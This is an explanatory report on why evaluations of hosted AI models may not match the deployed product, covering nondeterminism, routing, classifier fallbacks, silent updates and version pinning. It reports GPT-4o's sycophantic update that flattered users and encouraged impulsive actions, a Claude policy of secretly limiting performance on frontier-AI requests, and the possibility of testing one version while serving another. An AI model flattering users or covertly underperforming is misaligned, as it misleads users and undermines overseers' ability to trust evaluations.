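# Measuring hosted AI models that change: versions, nondeterminism and silent updates

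## What is being measured when a hosted model is tested

A hosted AI model runs on the provider's machines, and users reach it over a network. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, send text and get text back without ever holding a copy of the software. Governments, companies and researchers test hosted models to learn what they can do and how safely they behave, and use the results to make decisions about the product in public use. This assumes that the product in use is the same as the one tested. The assumption is weak for a hosted model because the provider can change the product at any time, for all users at once, without changing its name.

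### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, Claude's developer, puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters. The model consists of weights, the learned numbers that define it. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on additional data, for instance to make the model follow instructions. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, saved under its own identifier.

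For any text it receives, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one (Noble, *What is LLM temperature?*). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. With logits z and temperature T, token i has the probability

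p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of about 67% at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. At temperature 0 the formula is undefined, so the software takes the most probable token every time. When tokens are drawn at random, a different draw early in an answer changes the text that all later draws depend on, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

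Evaluators often use a token's log probability (the logarithm of its probability) where the provider reveals it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that access to these values easily reduces the variance of a test. If the model gives 67% probability to the correct letter of a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who can see that number knows the success rate immediately, while one who sees only answers has to estimate it by asking the question many times.

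Evaluators cannot always reduce randomness by lowering the temperature. Anthropic's developer API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python. Developers can still adjust reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out and offers five effort levels, with "high" as the default.

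### The path of a request

A program sends its request to an endpoint, meaning a network address and a model name. The name may identify a single snapshot, or it may be an alias that the provider can redirect to another snapshot, even one from a different generation of models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 1 December 2026 as the date from which Google routes requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, so code that calls the old names keeps working.

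After routing selects a snapshot, the system assembles the text for the model to process. It places a system prompt, the standing instructions from the provider or the company that built the application, before the user's words, and may add retrieved documents and tool output. Safety classifiers, automated checks for prohibited content, screen the request and may also cut off an answer while it is being generated. Serving software runs the weights on the provider's chips, usually for many customers' requests at a time. The deployed system consists of the weights and everything else that shapes the output in use.

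Classifiers can change which model answers a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works for Claude Fable 5 and several other models. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", not an error message. If the developer has switched on fallback, another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, answers the same request, and a field in the response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the system tends to send later turns of that conversation straight to the fallback model, though Anthropic warns that the requested model may run again at any time. When a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the partial text if the developer requested streaming and starts afresh otherwise.

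These handoffs are visible in the response, but a safeguard can also work invisibly. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a model) described a policy of limiting the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, recounts the outcry, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. Under the original policy, if the model scored low on such tasks, a tester could not have told from the responses alone whether the weights or the safeguard caused the low score.

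### Model, system and surface

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes providers make after release into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights through further training, distillation into a smaller model, or quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. The system layer covers the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the model, such as a chatbot and a developer interface, and switches from one model to another within a session.

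A change to GPT-6 Luna illustrates the model layer. OpenAI introduced the model in the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a version that has the same name but gives shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder variant. Factual errors rose on all six metrics that OpenAI measured. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. This change was not one, because OpenAI published the results with the dates of both versions.

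A change at the system layer can lower performance even when the weights stay the same. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final responses at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Developers who called the same models directly never had the instruction in their prompts.

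The same model name can refer to different models on different surfaces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new version of "GPT-5.6 Sol" for ChatGPT, while users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, stayed on the July version under the same name. Surfaces can also have different defaults. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically move a blocked Claude Fable 5 request to another model, but developers have to set this up themselves.

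### The measured quantity

A test of a hosted model estimates a success rate, and that rate belongs to a stated system, under stated settings, over a stated set of tasks. Suppose there are N tasks and a fixed rule for marking an attempt as a pass. For task i, let p_i be the probability that one attempt by this system, with these settings, passes. The measured quantity is the average

θ = (1/N) Σ_i p_i

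and the score in a report, the share of attempts that passed, is an estimate of θ. Change the system prompt, the effort level or the tasks and there is a different θ to estimate. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for a standard way to identify the "AI stack" under measurement, which is the part of this definition that published scores most easily leave vague.

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A capability test has 200 tasks, each marked pass or fail, and a regulator imposes stricter duties on any model with a success rate of at least 50%. With one attempt per task, the threshold is 100 passes. Model X passes 110 tasks when it runs without safety classifiers. With classifiers on, 30 of the 200 tasks trigger a block, including 24 that the model would have passed. If an older model answers the 30 blocked requests instead, it passes 10 of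 them.

| System under test | Passes out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, no classifiers | 110 | 55% |
| Model X with classifiers | 86 | 43% |
| Model X with classifiers and a fallback model | 96 | 48% |

Ignoring chance variation, each row is a correct measurement that could be reported as "the score of model X", but only one crosses the threshold. The same problem arises in real testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a blocked request typically scores zero, making it indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task. Inspect can therefore halt on a refusal, and it logs which model served each answer.

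The row the regulator needs depends on the question. If the question is the most a model could do when misused, Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators should have a version without safeguards, which corresponds to the 55%. If the question is what an ordinary account delivers, one of the lower figures is right. Providers already mix configurations within one report. For its August report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because most usage is at that level, and capability tests at the highest, so the two sets of figures describe different configurations of the same model. It also ran the tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards.

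The scoring rule is also part of what is being measured. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. The same answers from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol score 55.0 with the adjustment and 52.1 without it. Setup errors can also change a published score without any change to the model. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

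### Three ways for a result to miss the deployed model

Even a fully stated score can mislead, and the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is nondeterminism, which means that the same request to the same snapshot with the same settings can produce different outputs. Sampling accounts for much of it, but Anthropic cautions that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. One reason is the way servers process requests in batches. If the true pass rate in the example is 49%, a single run could easily return 102 passes and put the model over the threshold. The remedy for nondeterminism is to repeat the test, average the results and report the uncertainty.

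Repeating a test does not help when the system changes over time. Suppose a tester runs half of the 200 tasks before an update and half after it, and the two halves are equally hard. If the success rate is 56% before the update and 46% after it, the expected score is 51%, which is above the threshold even though the system now in service is below it. More runs spread across the update would only give a more precise estimate of an average that describes neither version. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this either. Abraham and Bucknall note that such controls reduce variation within one snapshot but do not guarantee that the snapshot stays in place. The tester needs a record of the version and date of every run, continued monitoring, and a rule for when to test again.

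A third failure can exist from the first day of release, because evaluators often test a pre-release snapshot that the provider supplies, and its weights may differ from those of the launched model. If they do, the test results describe a different model, even if monitoring shows that the released one stays unchanged for a year. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial incentive for this, since an owner can look better by using one version for the audit and another for customers. Ordinary late changes before a launch have the same effect without any bad faith. The remedy is either a checkable link between the tested and released versions, known as a chain of custody, or a smaller repeat test on the released model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

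These failures are easy to confuse. The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 had three causes, which began on different dates and affected different groups of users. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that it at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

### Who relies on the result

Abraham and Bucknall name regulators, deployers and researchers as the groups that increasingly use published evaluations as evidence, and each group needs the tested system to be the same in a different respect. A regulator who applies the 50% threshold assumes that the tested system is the one the public can reach through every product and interface. Testing the chatbot alone can't confirm this, because the API that other companies build on may use a different version, system prompt or classifier.

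The choice of host alone can make a published score inaccurate for a deployer, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The deployer assumes that the score holds for its own endpoint, today, with its own instructions in the system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not apply that filter. Anthropic says it updated its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on 6 August 2026, first on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

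Researchers assume that a model name in a paper still refers to the same version when someone repeats the experiment or compares a newer model with it. Providers do not always keep the version fixed in their own comparisons. In the August report, OpenAI took its figures for earlier models from the latest versions of those models, and noted that these figures may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

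## How much hosted models change under one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a study from Stanford and Berkeley, made changing models a public issue in July 2023. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, with the temperature set to 0.1 and the default system prompt. In one task, they told the models to think step by step and decide whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In the revised version, it fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

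### Changed behaviour or lost ability

The two sets of figures differ because the test changed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tried the same versions on 500 composite numbers and concluded that all of them were mostly guessing, with the March GPT-4 almost always guessing "prime" and the June GPT-4 "composite".

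The revised test used 500 primes and 500 composites, and its results support this reading for June. GPT-4 scored 51.1%, with 49.9 percentage points from composites and 1.2 from primes. It therefore classified 2.4% of the primes correctly, the same accuracy that the first version of the paper reported.

The March version performs better. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall accuracy of 84.0% means it also classified about 70% of the composites correctly. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and removed any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of these are even, and the March version could easily reject 16450 because it is even.

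Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, but developers regularly fine-tune it, which changes how it responds to a given prompt. The answer lengths fit this account. GPT-4's average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. Most of the 33-point drop therefore occurred because the instruction had helped the March version but no longer helped the June version.

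The code-writing task had a similar weakness. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if the whole answer would run as a program, so the June version lost marks for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said in a lecture that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to draw out what the models could do. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether the models were better or worse in general.

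Capability matters more to a regulator worried about misuse, and a better prompt might have recovered the March result. AI as Normal Technology concedes that a company whose product depends on a particular prompt has a broken product even if a different prompt would work.

The study is weak evidence of silent change, however, because OpenAI offered both versions at the same time and labelled them with different dates. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the two versions, not whether either changed under its own label. They showed that three months of ordinary updating could move a score on a narrow task by 33 points.

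### A survey of 189 endpoints

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months to test whether they stayed the same. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token, collecting over 1.7 million responses in total. They flagged a change when the averages moved far outside the endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring.

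The rates differed widely between providers. The last column of the table gives the highest rate compatible with the number of changes counted. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing so few changes would be less than 5%.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
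| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The calculation is simplest for a provider with no suspected changes. If changes arrive independently at a rate of λ per endpoint-year, the probability of seeing none in T endpoint-years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

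λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3.0 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43

for OpenAI, or roughly one change per endpoint every two years and four months. At the survey's average rate of 0.86, 6.9 endpoint-years would have produced about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3%. OpenAI's endpoints therefore do look more stable than the average. DeepSeek's zero comes from little more than a month on one endpoint and is almost worthless as evidence.

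One generous assumption behind OpenAI's bound is that the method catches every change. If it catches half, the bound doubles to 0.87. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately accepted missing small changes to avoid false alarms. They set the alarm threshold at 12 standard deviations above the running average and also required a minimum absolute size.

The other assumption is that endpoints change independently, but OpenAI runs all 19 of them. A retrained snapshot might affect only one endpoint, while new serving software could affect all of them on the same day. If every change affected every endpoint at once, watching 19 endpoints for an average of 4.4 months would give no more information than watching one for that long, and the bound would rise to about 8 changes a year. So the survey puts a much tighter bound on changes to individual OpenAI models than on changes to OpenAI's infrastructure.

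Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Chauvin and colleagues remark that users might reasonably expect these models to be more stable. The published weights stay the same, but a host can still change the numerical precision, the software or the chips. Hosts of open-weight models also accounted for most of the monitoring time, with 31.5 of the 42.8 endpoint-years if Azure, xAI and OpenAI are counted as the hosts of closed models. At equal rates, the open-weight hosts would have had about 27 of the 37 changes. The actual rates were about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year for open-weight hosts and 0.3 for hosts of closed models.

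Of the three remaining changes, two were on Microsoft's Azure and one was at xAI. One of the Azure changes affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while OpenAI's own endpoint for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o showed no change in the same months. This is a single case, but it suggests that evidence about a model on its developer's platform does not always apply to the model on another host.

Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of what had changed. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the flagged changes may be trivial. In one at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Two other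 changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints of the same model, so the total may include duplicates.

The method also requires endpoints that return log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them when the researchers checked. The survey's ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, and the survey did not cover consumer apps.

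### Faults in the serving system

Providers' own reports identify causes that the survey could not. They confirm that particular changes happened, but they are poor evidence of how often models change, because companies choose what to write up and usually do so after complaints.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes weeks of complaints about Claude to three infrastructure bugs. The first, which began on 5 August 2025, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the affected share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

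The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. The second was a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so an English prompt could produce Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and removed it from that model on 4 September, then from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September after similar complaints.

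The routing bug lasted longest. Anthropic started deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September, 44 days after the bug began. The model names stayed the same throughout.

An evaluation during the worst hour could have been badly wrong. In the invented test with a 50% threshold, a model might pass 52% of tasks on the correct servers and 30% on the wrong ones. With 16% of requests misrouted, its expected score would be 48.5%, below the threshold. A single tester could have seen a much larger or smaller effect, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

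Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. The evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems.

### Retraining under an unchanged name

OpenAI's best-known change was to a model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes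 the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before launch, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. It reconsidered after two days of monitoring and user feedback. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A tester who used ChatGPT daily that week would have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

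The episode lasted about five days, but such updates were routine. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024. It also said it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to communicate even subtle changes in future.

Disclosure was better in the autumn of 2026. On 7 October OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report for that month's update, with results on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), hallucinations, mental health and other subjects. When it retrained GPT-6 Luna 22 days later, it added an annex comparing the two dated versions. The average HealthBench answer became about 12% shorter, and the score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error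 of about 0.97 for the new version. The new version also had higher factual error rates than the first, though it still made fewer factual errors than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. Infobae notes that OpenAI showed the increase only in a chart, without figures.

The name users saw was still a poor guide to who received the change. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI's release notes announced an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT for people on the free and Go plans or without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only as a fallback after they had used up their GPT-6 messages. A subscriber could therefore get different models in the morning and the evening without any update in between.

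### Altered instructions and settings

Providers can change a product's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three such incidents in 2025 with Grok, its bot on his social network X. In February, after Grok briefly censored some sources, xAI blamed an unauthorised change. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone altered the prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement quoted by VentureBeat. The change became apparent when the bot repeatedly referred to "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible bypassed xAI's review process. xAI explained the incident within about two days and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

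Publication did not prevent the third incident, in which the bot kept its name, as it had in the other two. On the night of 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system added outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*. xAI noticed the offensive replies the next morning and found the cause by experimenting with different parts of the instructions. In the company's account, reproduced by Willison (2025), one of the lines responsible was an instruction not to fear offending people who are politically correct.

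The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 also came from changes around the model. Besides the instruction to write less, Anthropic identified two earlier causes. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the program appear frozen. It told users about the change in the product and reversed it on 7 April after they objected. On 26 March it introduced a bug while trying to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

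Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of that bug, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were also using different builds from the public. Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's report did not verify all of her claims, but the symptoms matched closely. Logs like these are much stronger evidence than a general impression that a model has got worse, because anyone can check when the pattern began.

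### Complaints about unchanged models

Users exposed several of these faults, but they also complain when nothing has changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng looked at pairs of models that had stayed the same. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Returning users became harsher, and newcomers were 11.6 points more critical on their first vote than newcomers a year earlier. The researchers attribute this to people getting used to better models and raising their standards.

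Opinion polls are nearly useless for detecting updates. In an Android Authority reader poll, reported in Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* in November 2026, more than 60% of over 1,200 respondents said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The respondents chose to take part, and rising expectations could produce the same result. The Gemini app can also choose a model according to the difficulty of the request, and may move paying users to a lighter model when they reach a limit, so some respondents may have been comparing two different models.

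### The claim that pinned versions stay fixed

Providers, however, assure developers that the weights behind pinned versions, which are endpoints tied to one dated snapshot, do not change. Chauvin and colleagues observe that such endpoints suggest a consistent model, but that users have no practical way to verify it. The disclosed incidents do not contradict the providers' assurance. OpenAI put its retrained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-6 Luna into ChatGPT, xAI's altered prompts went to the bot on X, and Anthropic says that the 2026 problems did not affect its API.

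But a promise not to change a model's weights does not cover everything that can change its outputs. In 2025, bugs that Anthropic blamed on infrastructure alone affected developers who used its API. In its report on the bugs, Anthropic also stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That statement covers only what the company does on purpose, so it can be true while 16% of requests go to the wrong servers.

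Temporary problems on APIs have continued. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI reported an incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), that affected three parts of its API. The first notice gave no cause, and "performance" may mean slow or failed requests rather than worse answers. Evaluators would still have good reason to set aside runs from that morning until OpenAI explained what had happened.

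### Pinned endpoints, third-party hosts and consumer apps

A regulator needs to know how long a result is likely to stay valid, which depends on the type of access. Suppose that changes arrive at a steady rate and the regulator relies on a result for three months.

For pinned endpoints on the developer's own platform, the upper bound of 0.43 changes a year for OpenAI's endpoints implies at most a 10% chance of a change in that time. The weights probably stay fixed, and serving faults are the more realistic danger. Anthropic's bugs show that a model can give different answers for weeks even when its name and weights stay the same. Confidence should be moderate for OpenAI and lower for other developers, because the 0.43 figure is based on one company's endpoints in 2025 and on the assumption that they change independently.

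At the survey's rate for open-weight models on third-party hosts, the chance of at least one suspected change in three months is about 24%. At Fireworks' rate, it is about 42%. Many of these changes may have little effect on a test score, but nobody outside the host can tell which. A result from one host should therefore not be assumed to hold for another, even when both run the same published weights.

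Consumer apps change so often that a score describes the product only on the day of the test. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in three months is 71%, before counting changes to system prompts, default settings or fallback models. Companies have become more open about retraining since 2025, but a regulator applying a test result to a consumer app should still assume that the app has changed unless the provider can show otherwise.

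## Recording exactly which version is tested

To show later whether a model has changed, an evaluator needs a record of the system tested. The model name is a starting point, but similar names can come with different guarantees from the provider. For example, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that the company can redirect, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot.

### What a model name promises

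Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that before the 4.6 generation, a snapshot's full name included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the short name was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model. In September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot. Since Claude 4.6, names have had no date, and each short name refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and that any new version gets a new name. It calls the opposite belief a common misconception. Abraham and Bucknall mistakenly give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage, though they describe Anthropic's scheme correctly in another.

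OpenAI also used to put dates in its snapshot names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Its pages for two newer models, *GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-6 Astra*, each list one undated name as the default snapshot. OpenAI says on both pages that snapshots lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". But neither page includes a commitment like Anthropic's to give every new version a new name, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API under the same name. An undated OpenAI name is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed version than an undated Claude name.

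Google offers auto-updated aliases, each of which "always points to the latest stable model", according to Google Cloud. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, it also switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to that model, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). An evaluation that used this alias from 18 to 20 May would have covered two models. Google promises the least stability for experimental models, warning that one "can be swapped for another without prior notice".

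A tester can avoid aliases by requesting a snapshot by its full name. With an alias, it is hard to find out later which snapshot it pointed to on a given day. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when the alias gpt-4o had started pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply was a table of current aliases and their targets, with no start dates. API responses usually include a model name, so the tester should save both that name and the one in the request with every answer.

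### Ten releases behind one name

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model under the API name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under that name in nineteen months of the company's release notes. When DeepSeek upgraded to DeepSeek V2.5, it pointed deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder, which had previously been different models, to the same new model. It kept both names so that customers' existing code would still work.

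DeepSeek published these updates, so they were not silent. But a paper that gives a score for "deepseek-chat" without a date could be describing any of the ten releases. With the date, a reader can look up the version in the release notes. Ten releases mean nine switches. If switches arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in three months is about 76%. The chance for GPT-4o in ChatGPT is slightly lower, at 71%, so this developer endpoint was no more stable than a consumer app.

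### Fingerprints

Some providers return a second label with each answer. OpenAI's is the system fingerprint, which "represents the backend configuration that the model runs with", according to *Create chat completion*. The field is optional, so a response may lack it. OpenAI designed it for use with a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, OpenAI expects the outputs to be "mostly" identical. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes a similar label that covers both model parameters and server settings.

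Because the label covers the whole configuration, a new fingerprint does not show whether the weights, software or hardware changed. It may not indicate a change at all. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports sending four requests to each of several GPT-3.5 model names. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo returned one fingerprint three times and another once. The snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 returned the same two fingerprints in the same proportions.

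Four requests to an old model are a tiny sample, but they show that OpenAI was serving one snapshot from at least two configurations at the same time. A tester should therefore compare the mix of fingerprints over many requests. If a new fingerprint suddenly accounts for half of the responses, the tester has good reason to rerun the evaluation.

### How much an outsider can trace

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to measure how well an outsider can connect a published evaluation to the model in service. It assesses nine companies that provide access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that run models from several developers. Twenty-nine questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, model retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility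 and outside monitoring, and hosts get four questions of their own.

One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, an access date and a quotation for each score. A co-author then audited the more than 270 evidence entries but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Small differences between the totals are therefore unreliable. OpenAI has the most points (23 out of 37), but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage (22 out of 35) because it has no comparable chatbot, so two questions did not apply to it.

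The answers to individual questions are more useful:

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Comparisons of safety results between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
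| A way for outsiders to tie an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most providers publish safety results, but hardly any identify the snapshot that produced them. Eight providers keep a changelog, but only three or four of these changelogs (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.

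The zeros are the best-supported results, because the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and the appendices of safety reports for counterexamples before accepting them. A zero means only that they found no public disclosure. It is not evidence that a provider keeps poor internal records or serves a different model from the one it tested.

Anthropic is the partial exception in the table. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. A regulator worried about misuse may want that maximum, but it does not describe the model that customers use.

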